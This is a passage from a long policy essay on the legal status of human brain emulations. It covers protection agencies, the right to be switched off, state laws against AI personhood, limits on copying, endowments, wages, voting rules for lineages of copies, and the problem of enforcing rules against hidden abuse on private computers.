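He argues that whether it is wrong to put someone in that position depends on what other people will do with the power. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life. But the child's body will contain a device that lets Balthasar change its personality or kill it by pressing a button. If everyone in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires, it is permissible to accept the offer. If nearly everyone is selfish and many enjoy causing pain, it is wrong to accept. The child is equally vulnerable in both worlds, so vulnerability alone doesn't make it wrong to create the child.

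Scientists who create emulations are in Balthasar's position, but in a world where most people are mainly self-interested. Chomanski concludes that institutions must give both scientists and regulators self-interested reasons to protect emulations.

He doubts that a single official protector would manage this. Interest groups could capture a licensing board, as critics of proposals to license parents have warned. Several studies found that child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect research subjects. Voters could in principle correct a bad regulator, but most know little about policy and may not care enough about emulations to learn more.

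His alternative is to have protection agencies and countries compete for emulations. Emulations that earn money would pay an agency to protect them, and switch to another if the service was poor. Agencies would look for mistreated emulations because each one is a potential customer, and might find hidden laboratories by monitoring energy use. Emulations could also choose their citizenship, so countries would compete for their taxes. Emulated animals can't sign contracts, so he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, though he admits this would give those outsiders a financial interest in abuse. He calls his proposals schematic, and worries that countries might compete for research by narrowing their definitions of abuse.

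Chomanski is right that enforcers need watching, but his solution of competing protection agencies assumes a freedom that emulations may not have. To switch agencies, an emulation has to send a message out and then leave, and the operator controls whether it can do either. An agency could help only if it had the power to enter the operator's data centre. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that competing protection agencies in one territory would tend to give way to a single dominant one, restoring the monopoly Chomanski wants to avoid.

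The emulations in most danger would also be the least able to pay for protection. In the earlier example of falling wages, a lawyer with ten cents an hour left after rent has about $876 a year for everything else, including protection, and an enslaved emulation has no money.

Chomanski's evidence against public bodies doesn't show that private ones would do better. Competition can fail badly when customers find it hard to leave. Atul Gupta and colleagues found that short-stay patients in American nursing homes were about 10% more likely to die if a private-equity firm owned the home.

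Some philosophers would object earlier, to the genie's offer itself. In the republican tradition, a slave with a kind master is still a slave, so putting a child at Balthasar's mercy wrongs the child even if he never presses the button. The first world is safe only because everyone in it is good, which seems to be a reason to choose people carefully as well as design institutions.

### When an emulation asks to be switched off

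Suppose that every day for a subjective month, an emulation has asked the company that runs her to switch her off. Independent doctors find no fault in the software and no sign of psychosis. The company refuses because it paid for her scan and her work is profitable.

If an emulation has full human rights and wants to be switched off, the closest precedent is an English case from 2002. Ms B, who was paralysed from the neck down, wanted her doctors to turn off her ventilator. They had grown attached to her and refused. The court ruled that she was competent to decide and that the hospital was treating her unlawfully. She moved to another hospital, where doctors withdrew the ventilator and she died. An emulation could argue that she is also refusing a machine that keeps her alive. But if the computer is her body, as Sandberg suggests, switching it off looks more like assisted suicide, which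 many countries forbid.

Pausing is an option that Ms B did not have. The company would have to pause the emulation as soon as she asked to die, which would end any suffering, and resume her only for short interviews until a court was sure that she meant it. The court would have to measure any waiting period in subjective time, because two weeks on the clock would be nearly four years at 100 times human speed. Its order would also have to cover her saved states, or the company could delete her and restart a version saved before she asked to die.

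A licensing regime would treat her request differently. Britain's embryo research law lets the people whose eggs and sperm made an embryo withdraw their consent before researchers use it. A similar rule for emulations would give the decision to the original person, or to instructions she left before the scan. The law also set a 14-day limit on keeping embryos, and a similar fixed limit for emulations would kill some that wanted to live.

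British rules on animal experiments come closer to helping. Researchers need a licence, and regulators weigh the harm to the animals against the expected benefit before granting one. An inspector can also order researchers to kill an animal that is suffering excessively. An inspector could do the same for an emulation too damaged to speak, which would help the incurable "patients" Sandberg worried about. But the woman in this case might show no sign of suffering, and animal rules would not take her wishes into account.

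Licensing does make monitoring easier, because it limits how many organisations can create such minds, as *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience* points out.

Contract with self-ownership gives an uploaded person the quickest answer if she owns her hardware, since she can turn it off herself. If she rents it, the company may say she can't leave until she pays what she owes. American law has refused to let employers hold people this way. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in effect made it a crime to quit a job while in debt to the employer. But that protection would help her only if the law counted her as a person.

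Chomanski's agencies have little reason to help an emulation who wants to be switched off, because she would stop paying them. A country that taxes her would also lose money. She could avoid this problem if the person she was copied from had paid an agency in advance. Chomanski mentions such contracts, but thinks they would work most simply if the emulation is the same person as the original.

The decision should therefore belong to the emulation, as it would under full human rights, and operators should need a licence that they lose if they ignore that decision. Contracts can settle ordinary matters such as rent and working hours, but they should not be able to take away the right to be switched off.

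### Research rules and brain data

The Common Rule, the main set of American rules on human research, defines a human subject as "a living individual" about whom researchers obtain information. A subject may "discontinue participation at any time". The rules mainly cover research that federal agencies carry out or fund, so a private company could often avoid them. They would cover a volunteer during interviews and brain recordings, but only until she died. Her emulation could claim to be a living individual, but a court might well say that a program isn't alive.

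The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, protects information about an "identified or identifiable natural person". Its preamble excludes the dead but lets member countries add their own rules, and Denmark protects personal data for ten years after death. In much of Europe, a dead volunteer's scan would therefore have no protection under the regulation, except perhaps for what it revealed about living people. If a court accepted that an emulation is a natural person, the emulation could ask for a copy of its data and, in some circumstances, have the data erased, which could give it a way to leave or to die.

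Newer laws on brain data have a different gap. Colorado's 2024 law covers measurements of nervous system activity, but not a map of a dead brain's structure.

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Under the Recommendation, which is not binding, governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought and require informed consent. Its principles suit the recording and scanning of a volunteer's brain fairly well. They apply to a running emulation only by analogy, because they are meant to protect people from devices that read or alter their nervous systems, and an emulation's nervous system is software.

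### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states have passed laws that could decide an emulation's legal status, though the sponsors were not thinking about emulations. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts such bills in 12 states since 2022. By 1 September 2026, they had become law in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

Idaho's nonpersonhood law was the first, and took effect in July 2022. It says that "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". According to Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, its sponsor warned of an orangutan with legal rights and a brothel staffed by robots. The first draft said only "animals", which would have included people, so the sponsor had to submit a corrected version. The statute doesn't define artificial intelligence. A lawyer for an emulation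 could argue that the term means minds that engineers design, and that her client is a copy of a natural mind, but the other side could still win by showing that a computer is an inanimate object.

The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024), which its sponsor said "identifies personhood as a human being", defines a human being as "a member of the species classified as Homo sapiens". An emulation may not qualify, because it has no body or DNA. The law also forbids courts, agencies and the legislature to recognise artificial intelligence or an inanimate object as a person, even in the limited way that they recognise companies. It doesn't define artificial intelligence, so a court might borrow the definition in another Utah law, given in Counsel Stack's *Utah Statutes § 13-72-101* (2026), which covers any "machine-based system" that makes decisions "influencing real or virtual environments".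 That definition would include an emulation that decides to open a door in its simulated house.

Utah's homicide law covers an unborn child "at any stage of its development", according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a California Law Review article. An embryo with no neurons would therefore have more protection in Utah than a copy of an adult's entire brain.

North Dakota's law leaves the most room to argue that an emulation is a person. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* removes artificial intelligence from the definition of "person", but as Liebman explains, the law only governs how courts read the word in other statutes and doesn't forbid anyone to grant personhood. The code also counts every "individual" as a person, and *Other general definitions* defines an individual as "a human being". That section doesn't mention species, so an emulation could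 claim to be a human being.

Tennessee law leaves almost no room for an emulation to be a legal person. According to the summary on FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, a "person" in Tennessee law no longer includes "a software program". Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) presents the measure as a response to chatbots running for office and robots running companies. The bill as introduced, which LegiPlex reproduces, would also have defined a natural person as a living member of our species, but this definition doesn't appear in the summary of the final law.

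Ohio's proposal goes further. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". Few judges would decide a case on the philosophical objection that an emulation thinks rather than simulates thinking. The bill also declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law, in a clause quoted in the forum post *Ohio House Bill 469*. It was still in a House committee in March 2026, according to the Ohio Legislature.

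| State | Key words | Status | Would it cover an emulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | "artificial intelligence", "inanimate objects" | In force since July 2022 | Probably |
| North Dakota | "artificial intelligence", "an inanimate object" | Enacted in 2023 | Arguable |
| Utah | "artificial intelligence", "an inanimate object" | In force since May 2024 | Probably |
| Tennessee | "a software program" | Enacted in April 2026 | Almost certainly |
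| Ohio | "simulating humanlike cognitive functions" | Not enacted by September 2026 | Almost certainly |

No court has ruled on whether Utah's ban is valid. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) called the ban vague and unconstitutional, but Liebman reports that a judge dismissed the case in May 2025 without deciding that question, because the court could not hear that kind of dispute. The bills meet little resistance elsewhere. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on all the bills, found virtually no organised opposition, and Oklahoma's House passed its version 94 to 2.

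An emulation might get around some of these laws by acting through a company, since companies are legal persons. AI Frontiers notes that the laws don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a company. The company could own the emulation's hardware, hold its savings and sue an abusive operator. But someone else would have to own the shares, and that owner could stop supporting the emulation. Some of the newer bills, including Ohio's, would also bar AI from holding corporate office.

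### Banning cruelty without granting personhood

A legislature can outlaw cruelty to emulations without calling them persons. A supporter of the Utah ban said the state already had ways to ensure humane treatment of animals without giving them a person's rights. A cruelty law would put duties on owners and leave prosecution to the state, and the four enacted bans don't clearly forbid such a law. It would be much easier to pass than full rights but also much weaker, because the emulation would have no right to leave or to be switched off, and, as Wyeth noted, countries with animal cruelty laws still have factory farms.

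Declarations that AI can't be sentient are more dangerous to emulations than bans on AI personhood. If Ohio's bill passed, someone who tortured an emulation could argue in court that, under state law, the victim couldn't feel anything. Missouri has considered a similar declaration.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticizes these measures for having no expiry date or provision for scientific review. It suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Either would help, but a review could take years, and an emulation running at 100 times human speed would experience a century in each year. States could deal with uploaded people now by adding a sentence saying that "artificial intelligence" does not include software that reproduces the functioning of a particular human's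 brain. This would not make emulations legal persons, but it would leave courts free to hear an emulation's request for help.

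## Rules for copying, work and voting

Most rich countries let people have as many children as they like, and also provide for children whose parents can't or won't. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), show how these two principles could conflict once people can copy themselves. They imagine an upload who wants the largest possible clan. She copies herself, and each copy shares her wish, so it copies itself too. Soon the clan can't pay for its electricity and hardware. The welfare system then supports the copies, but it runs out of money if the clan grows faster than the economy.

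Suppose a country of 10 million people pays everyone $20,000 a year, for a total of $200 billion. As in the earlier example of the lawyers, hardware for one emulation rents for $1 an hour, or $8,760 a year. A clan that starts with one upload and doubles every day has 16.8 million members after 24 days. Split equally among the humans and emulations, the $200 billion then comes to about $7,500 each, which is less than an emulation's rent and far less than a human needs. Factories could hardly build computers that fast, but a clan that doubled once a year would reach the same size in 24 years.

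*Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) describes a similar dilemma, the "Copy or Vote Paradox". A self-aware machine reads *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, the 1942 Supreme Court decision that called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man", and claims the right to copy itself. Its copies then ask to vote. Granting both rights would overwhelm the system of government, but Calo leaves open which one the state should refuse. He saw little sign in 2015 that such machines were coming, and used the paradox to show how badly people underestimate the legal trouble these machines would cause.

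Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that emulations are too close to human minds to be denied human rights as a different kind of being, though very alien minds might deserve different treatment. They suggest testing a rule for emulations by asking whether people would accept it for humans who had the same powers. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how many babies people made. The test therefore allows a limit on mass copying, but probably not a law that stops an emulation from ever making a single copy.

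### Who may make a copy

If the law did not restrict copying, uploads' wages would fall towards the cost of renting the hardware they run on. Hanson thought the market would discourage reckless copying. Uploads who copied themselves just because they liked having copies around would become numerous for a while, but in the long run they would lose out to uploads who copied only when it was profitable. But they would lose out because their copies ran out of money and lost their hardware, so the copies would die because of a decision that someone else made.

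Requiring the consent of the person being copied would outlaw piracy and forced copying. It would do little about poverty, because copies of one willing person could fill a whole profession. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) warns that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass", with every member's consent. It adds that nobody should make a mind that will probably suffer, even if that mind would endorse being created. Consent also protects copies least when the person giving it doesn't care what happens to them, because she can agree to almost anything without having to live with it herself.

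A quota directly limits the number of copies. In the lawyers' example, a limit of 10,000 copies would keep the wage at $5 an hour. But a permit to run one more lawyer would then be worth up to $4 an hour, or $35,040 a year, and the copy might receive none of it. An investor could buy the permit, start the copy, and make her repay him out of her wages. Each copy would have to own her permit outright to benefit from the quota.

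Regulators would also have to count every copy anyone starts. If they counted only the copies running at one time, employers could replace all 10,000 lawyers every hour and start 87.6 million copies a year without breaking the limit.

### Fifty years' rent in advance

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs before creating them. At $1 an hour, fifty years of running time costs

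$1 × 24 × 365 × 50 = $438,000.

If each copy owns its endowment, the trade in disposable workers ends. An employer who staffed one job around the clock with a new copy every hour would have to fund 8,760 endowments a year, or about $3.8 billion, compared with one endowment for a single long-lived worker.

The employer must never get the endowment back, even when the copy is deleted. If he did, he would lose only the interest, which at 5 per cent a year is $2.50 for each hour-long life. If a fresh copy does three times the work of an ordinary emulation, starting her would still be profitable wherever ordinary wages were above about $1.17 an hour. Nor should a copy who dies early be able to leave the endowment to another member of her lineage, because a lineage that accepts deletion could pass the same $438,000 from copy to copy indefinitely. The endowment must also be a gift, because a copy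 who had to repay it would start life in debt.

The law should measure the fifty years in subjective time. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, an emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power, so fifty subjective years should cost roughly the same at human speed or at 100 times that speed. If her fund earns 3 per cent a year above inflation, an emulation running at human speed could cover the rent with about $225,000. At 100 times that speed she would need nearly the whole $438,000, because the fifty years pass in six months and her savings have almost no time to grow. Below a certain speed, each subjective year becomes more expensive, because a slow emulation takes up as much memory as a fast one.

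The main objection to endowments is that poor emulations couldn't afford to have copies. The table shows how long a lawyer would take to save one endowment if she worked around the clock and spent money only on rent.

| Hourly wage | Left after a year's rent | Time to save $438,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $429,240 | 1 year |
| $5 | $35,040 | 12.5 years |
| $1.10 | $876 | 500 years |

Human parents don't have to put up the money for raising a child before it is born, though the US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income couple would spend about $234,000 raising a child born in 2015 to the age of 17. Under a strict endowment rule, companies and rich lineages would produce nearly all new emulations, and a poor upload could not afford to create even one companion.

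A public fund could pay for one copy per lineage, or for a few chosen by lottery. Legislators could also accept a smaller deposit from a parent who takes on a legal duty to support the copy, as human parents do. That exception should not extend to companies. Bostrom and Shulman want the state to regulate the creation of digital minds partly because the firms and governments that make them may lack a parent's sympathy.

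### Pay, hours and short lives

Hanson told Gizmodo that an emulation's wage would fall to the cost of its hardware, plus a share of the cost of training for the job, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. The training share would be tiny if thousands of copies split it. He agreed that a minimum wage could raise an emulation's pay, though at a cost to any country that enacted one.

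A minimum wage of $5 would leave work for only 10,000 of the 45,500 lawyers in the earlier example. An unemployed emulation with no savings stops running, whereas an unemployed human can often live on benefits or with relatives. The minimum wage might even encourage waste. Because every job would pay at least $5 an hour, a lineage that didn't mind losing copies might start several for each vacancy and let those that weren't hired run out of money.

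Higher wages would also make slavery more profitable. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes an account of serfdom which argues that nobody gains by enslaving a worker whose free wage would barely cover his living costs. Serfdom had withered in crowded Europe by 1300, but Russian landowners forced their peasants into serfdom when rich new land made labour scarce. By the same logic, an owner would save $876 a year by enslaving an emulation whose free wage was $1.10 an hour, and $35,040 if that wage was $5.

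Labour scarcity has not always led to coercion. After the Black Death, labour became scarce across much of Europe, but serfdom declined in the west and later tightened in the east. Scarcity gives employers a motive to coerce workers, but whether they can depends on laws and politics. The argument therefore supports pairing a minimum wage with inspections, but it is a poor reason to keep paying emulations $1.10.

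Limits on working hours have to use subjective time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose, without arguing for it, that when the length of an experience matters morally, its subjective length is what counts. A law that allowed 40 hours of clock time a week would let an employer make an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed work 40,000 subjective hours a week, which is more than four and a half years without a break.

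Rest is also expensive for a person who pays rent for every hour she runs. At human speed, a week's hardware costs $168, so someone working 40 hours has to earn at least $4.20 an hour to stay alive. At $1.10 an hour, she would earn $44 and lose her computer. At $5, she would have only $32 a week left after rent. Her employer might offer to pause her between shifts, which would save most of the rent, but she wouldn't notice the pauses, and her life would consist entirely of work. The law would have to guarantee her free time while she is running.

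An employer could get round any limit on hours by deleting a tired worker and starting a fresh copy, so the limit also needs a ban on short-lived copies. Whether that ban is right in itself depends on what ending a copy means. If it is like forgetting an evening, as some uploads might sincerely believe, a ban gives up large gains in productivity for no benefit. If it is death, allowing the practice means allowing mass killing. Shulman and Bostrom think that a mind who dies young, when it could have lived for a long time, may have an especially strong claim to more life. The endowment could avoid the need to settle the disagreement. Each copy, even one made for an hour's work, would have fifty years of life paid for and could decide when the work ended whether she wanted them.

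To protect people from low wages, Hanson advised them to diversify before uploading arrived, for example by selling fractions of their future wages for shares in investment funds. Ownership could also help emulations. If they owned part of the companies that rent out computers, they would get some of their rent back as dividends. But a dividend paid to every copy would reward copying and run out, just as the basic income did. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would require limits on reproduction almost immediately. Paying one dividend per lineage would remove the reward for copying, but members of a large lineage would be poor because of someone else's choice.

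### Hanson's case for taxing copies instead

Hanson thinks restrictions of this kind would waste an enormous opportunity. Clients in the earlier example spend a total of $50,000 an hour on lawyers, however many lawyers there are. They get 1,000 hours of work if there are 1,000 lawyers and 45,500 hours if there are 45,500. A limit of 10,000 copies would reduce the 45,500 hours by 78 per cent. He argues that even if people lose their jobs, those who own a share of the growing economy would still be better off.

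If politicians insist on doing something, he would rather they taxed uploads and copies and compensated the losers. Suppose each emulated lawyer pays a tax of $1 an hour. The most willing upload still wants $1.10 after tax, so copying stops when the wage falls to $2.10, with about 23,800 lawyers at work. The tax raises about $23,800 an hour, enough to give each of the 1,000 lawyers who lost their jobs almost $24 an hour without working. Clients would still get nearly 24 times as much legal work as before.

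The emulations, however, would still have ten cents an hour left after rent. Hanson conceded in a footnote that, if one counts each copy separately, the tax would take from the poor to benefit the relatively rich. Giving the money back to the copies wouldn't help either, because paying each lawyer $1 an hour would cancel the tax, and copying would resume until the wage fell back to $1.10.

He also argued that delay would make inequality worse. Hardware would keep improving, so by the time uploading became legal, the first few uploads could run very fast and fill most jobs with their copies before anyone else had a chance. The change would also be more sudden and more likely to cause unrest. These are good objections to postponing uploading, but they have little force against limits on copying, which would stop the first few dozen uploads from taking all the jobs.

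Hanson admitted that political systems often fail to find deals that benefit everyone, and that people who didn't diversify might later demand that politicians rescue them. He also warned that taxing uploads especially heavily, or treating them as property, might provoke a revolt.

The deeper disagreement is over whether the 35,500 lawyers whom a limit of 10,000 would prevent would have lives worth living. Hanson expects they would, in which case the limit does harm. If he is wrong, it prevents a great deal of misery. It makes sense for a government to start with a strict limit and relax it as evidence comes in about how low-paid emulations feel, because it can allow more copies later but can't easily get rid of people who already exist.

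### How to count a lineage's votes

Americans cast about 158 million votes in the 2020 presidential election. If each copy could vote and cost $1 an hour to run, someone could outvote the entire country by running 160 million copies for the hour it takes to vote. This would cost $160 million, about 1 per cent of what campaigns spent on that year's federal elections.

A waiting period would stop this crude version. If a copy had to wait 18 years for a vote, as a child does, nobody could create an electorate overnight. But copies with jobs pay their own rent, so a lineage could wait out the 18 years at no cost. Reason reports that Hanson imagines billions or even trillions of emulations in each lineage, so the ordinary demand for workers could give a single lineage more votes than all of humanity, even if it wasn't trying to win.

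If each emulation had one vote, humans and small lineages would lose all influence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital majority would control welfare payments and property law. An upload who refused to copy herself, perhaps because she thought the copies would have bad lives, would lose influence to one who copied herself without such scruples.

Dearnaley proposes the opposite in *3. Uploading*, where he would count only the biological person from whom an emulation descends. Someone who uploads destructively passes her single vote to her upload. If she survives the scan or her upload makes copies, all versions of her must share that vote under rules he doesn't specify. He thinks only this arrangement fits people's instinctive sense of fairness. It also makes copying useless for winning elections.

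The rule becomes more unjust as the copies diverge. After thirty years, a million copies of one woman may have different jobs, friends and politics, and some may not have spoken to the others for decades. Each would have a millionth of a vote, less say than anyone else over laws that could decide whether she lives. A thief could also use the rule against a political opponent by making a million illegal copies of her, which would reduce her own share of the vote to almost nothing.

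Dearnaley applies the same rule to human rights and moral worth, which is much more dangerous. If a million copies count as one person, torturing all of them is no worse than torturing one. Bostrom and Shulman hold instead that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, and copies who have lived apart for years aren't even running the same program. Legislators could reasonably divide one vote among copies, because a vote is a share of power over other people, but they should give every copy full protection from cruelty.

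One of Dearnaley's general arguments for equality also counts against his voting rule. In the comments under his post, he says that a technologically advanced society must avoid having a large class of resentful people, because they can do too much damage. A million people sharing one vote would be such a class. The reader he was answering wondered whether the argument applies to uploads, since troublemakers "can just be powered down". If they can be, copies would badly need protection that doesn't depend on votes.

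Shulman and Bostrom suggest a version in which whoever makes copies would have to share her own voting power with them, so more of the loss of influence would fall on the person who decides to copy. Suppose Ann makes one copy, Beth, and they get half a vote each. If Beth then makes three copies, the four of them share Beth's half and have an eighth each, while Ann keeps her half. An equal split of the original vote would leave all five with a fifth, so Ann would lose influence because of Beth's decision. But under the suggested rule, Beth's copies still get only an eighth each because of a choice they didn't make. Bostrom and Shulman would also consider limiting the political power of illegal mass copies to discourage people from making them, but the person who loses influence that way may be a kidnapping victim.

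One compromise is to let a lineage's votes grow more slowly than its membership. Hanson noted that a large family of copies would have obvious candidates to represent it in a legislature. In 1946, the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed that countries in a world assembly should have votes in proportion to the square root of their populations. Under that formula, a lineage of a million would have 1,000 votes, and 1,000 lineages of a trillion members each would have a billion votes in total, about as many as India has voters. Each member of a large lineage would have far less than one vote. A lineage would still gain votes by growing, but it could not easily win an election by copying itself.

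### Minds with unusually strong claims

Equal treatment could also impoverish humans even if no one cheats. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a mind that gets far more wellbeing than a human can from the same resources. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from everyone else's sacrifices that a simple utilitarian would have to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways a digital mind could come to resemble a utility monster. Three apply to ordinary uploads, which are quick to copy, cheap to maintain and able to live many subjective years in one calendar year. Most of the others, such as pleasures more intense than any human brain can feel, would require redesigning the mind.

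If the money that keeps one human alive for a day could keep an emulation alive for a year, a welfare office trying to do the most good would always pay the emulation. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. To a utilitarian, the third division is 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich that even a ten-thousandth of its wealth would be enormous.

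*Propositions* also suggests more generous minimums, up to perhaps 10 per cent for existing humanity, though it presents the case for that figure as weaker than the case for guaranteeing everyone an extremely good life. The paper offers all of this very tentatively, and one of its authors calls it "the wreckage of an abandoned book project" in the discussion under *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*.

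The division is attractive before the new minds exist, but would be hard to maintain afterwards. Humans would be outnumbered and slower, and would hold a share that the new minds could put to better use. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement. Designers of new minds might manage that, but a sponsor of uploads could only choose people who keep their promises and hope that their copies do too.

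Beings that can suffer intensely can also have strong claims. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because an animal can lose its whole future in moments in a fire but can gain far less from one meal. An emulated human would inherit that imbalance. They want any compromise to include measures against creating extremely bad lives, even if those measures somewhat disadvantage humans, and nearly every moral view could support that.

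### Which rules need the others

Legislators should settle the voting rule first, because if the copies of one person held a majority of votes, they could repeal the limits on copying and work. Under one vote per emulation, the officials who issued copying permits would in effect choose the electorate, and every party would want to control them. If copying brings few extra votes, legislators can design the limits around the welfare of the copies.

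Copying rules have to come before most work rules. Without a limit on the number of copies, a minimum wage leaves some of them unable to pay their rent, and a shared dividend runs out. An emulation working a 40-hour week needs a wage of at least $4.20 to cover its rent, unless somebody else helps pay it. A proper endowment would achieve much of what all these rules are meant to achieve, since an emulation with fifty years' rent in the bank can turn down a bad job. But nobody would endow the first uploads unless their sponsor had to.

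The threat of personal punishment doesn't deter people who accept deletion, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest sanctions against their group's goals or whoever created them. For example, a court could confiscate a lineage's savings or suspend its right to make copies.

These rules require an accurate register of which copies are running, which scan each came from and who started it. An employer who keeps a copy off the register can avoid paying its endowment and wages, and nobody will know to check its hours.

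## Enforcing the rules on private and foreign computers

A register of emulations works only if owners report what they run. A man who keeps a stolen copy of someone on a computer in his basement will not report her, and he can delete every record of what he did to her.

In the 2025 discussion of Wyeth's proposal, the commenter who doubted that governments would keep protecting minds unable to rebel gave such hidden abuse as a reason not to want a world of emulations at all. The commenter thought ordinary citizens would be just as helpless against a government with an army of autonomous drones. Large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and uploading allows larger ones than ever before.

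Wyeth agreed that people should have a plan, and said he could already see several reasonable ones, though he didn't describe them. But he thought the commenter was holding uploading to a standard of proof that people don't apply to other ideas.

History only partly supports the commenter. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, although enslaved people had no votes in Parliament, and then paid for a naval squadron to chase slave ships for half a century. Emulations who do complex work would have some power because they could strike or do the job badly. But a victim whose owner keeps her for amusement would have no such power and would depend entirely on outsiders who care about her and can find her.

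### Why cruelty laws fail on farms

Wyeth suggested that emulations might be easier to find and monitor than people or animals. This is plausible because emulations need a lot of hardware, and a computer can keep a complete record of everything that happens to them. But he also pointed out that factory farms exist in countries with animal cruelty laws.

The farms are a worse precedent than the basement because nobody has to hide them. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. The main American animal welfare law doesn't cover animals raised for food, and the federal law on humane slaughter doesn't cover poultry. Most states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws, so a practice becomes legal there once enough farms adopt it. Several states have made it a crime to film secretly on farms, although courts have struck down some of these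 laws.

If a cruelty law for emulations exempted customary industry practice, employers would decide what counts as cruelty. Starting a frightened copy for an hour's work and then deleting her might become customary within a year. Emulations have a big advantage over chickens because they can describe what is happening to them, and some will have living relatives who vote. But their labour would also be worth far more than meat, so the industry would have more money to defend its exemptions.

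Better surveillance can help only with cruelty that the law already forbids, and in those cases the size of the computer matters most.

### How many emulations a computer can run

The number of emulations a computer can run at once is

N = C / (P × s),

where C is the number of operations it performs per second, P is the number one emulation needs at human speed, and s is the running speed relative to a human. The table applies this to a machine that performs 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second.

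| Each emulation needs | At a tenth of human speed | At human speed | At 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 100 | 10 | none |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 1 | none | none |

Nobody knows which row is right. The neuron models described earlier need somewhat less than the first row shows, and an emulation that had to track molecules could need more than the last.

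A machine this powerful would take roughly 100,000 of today's best processors. By the earlier memory estimate, they could hold only about 11 to 22 emulations, regardless of the speeds in the table. Each processor would use about two kilowatts, including cooling, so even one emulation would need 9–18 megawatts, enough for thousands of homes and too much to hide in a basement. One company in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, and one Dutch company makes all the machines that print their finest details, so governments could record where the processors go.

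This control weakens as hardware gets cheaper. Suppose a processor costs $40,000 now and the price of the same capacity halves every two and a half years.

| Years from now | Processors for one emulation | Who could afford them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $180–360 million | Governments and large companies |
| 10 | $11–23 million | Many companies, some rich individuals |
| 20 | $0.7–1.4 million | Small companies |
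| 30 | $44,000–88,000 | Anyone who can afford an expensive car |
| 40 | $2,700–5,500 | Most households in rich countries |

The price of memory has fallen more slowly than the price of computing, so the real decline could take longer, though more efficient software could speed it up. Either way, a law that licenses only large computers would have to keep lowering its threshold, until inspectors were responsible for millions of homes instead of a few hundred data centres.

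Smugglers already evade American export controls on AI processors. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought about 140,000 processors into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If each had 80 gigabytes of memory, 140,000 processors could together hold four to eight emulations.

An abuser can also save money by running his victim slowly. At a hundredth of human speed, she needs a hundredth of the computing power, and he can store her data in slower, cheaper memory. She would still experience a full day of pain every 100 days. A threshold based on computing speed would miss her, so regulators should also watch for unusually large amounts of memory.

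### Stolen computing power

A criminal might be able to steal computing power instead of buying it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Emulating a million machines to investigate botnets* (2010) explains that hackers do this with botnets, which are networks of infected computers. A botnet may include tens of thousands or even millions of machines and is difficult to track. Criminals were already selling stolen computing power by 2011, when The Register's *Crooks make it rain by seeding cloud with zombies* described malware that signed infected computers up to a service for testing financial trading software. The service credited the hackers' account for the work those computers did.

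If each infected computer had 8 gigabytes of memory to spare, a botnet of 160,000 to 325,000 computers could hold one emulation. It would be slow because the parts of a brain constantly exchange signals. If each step of the program simulates a millisecond of brain activity and messages between computers take 100 milliseconds, the emulation runs at a hundredth of human speed at best. This makes a botnet a poor way to exploit an emulation for its work, but it might be good enough for a sadist or a kidnapper.

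Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing power, but is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if thieves can usually take it. Once emulations can do most jobs, a country that steals computers also gains workers and soldiers.

They also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This is a serious drawback of the ban on human runs recommended earlier. On the assumptions in the table, if the first human emulation runs 20 years later, the same money will buy 256 times as many copies, and many more people will be able to run them in secret. A ban is still better than experimenting on people with an unproven method. But governments that impose one should use the time to build the licensing and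 inspection system, because they will have fewer years to test it before hardware becomes cheap.

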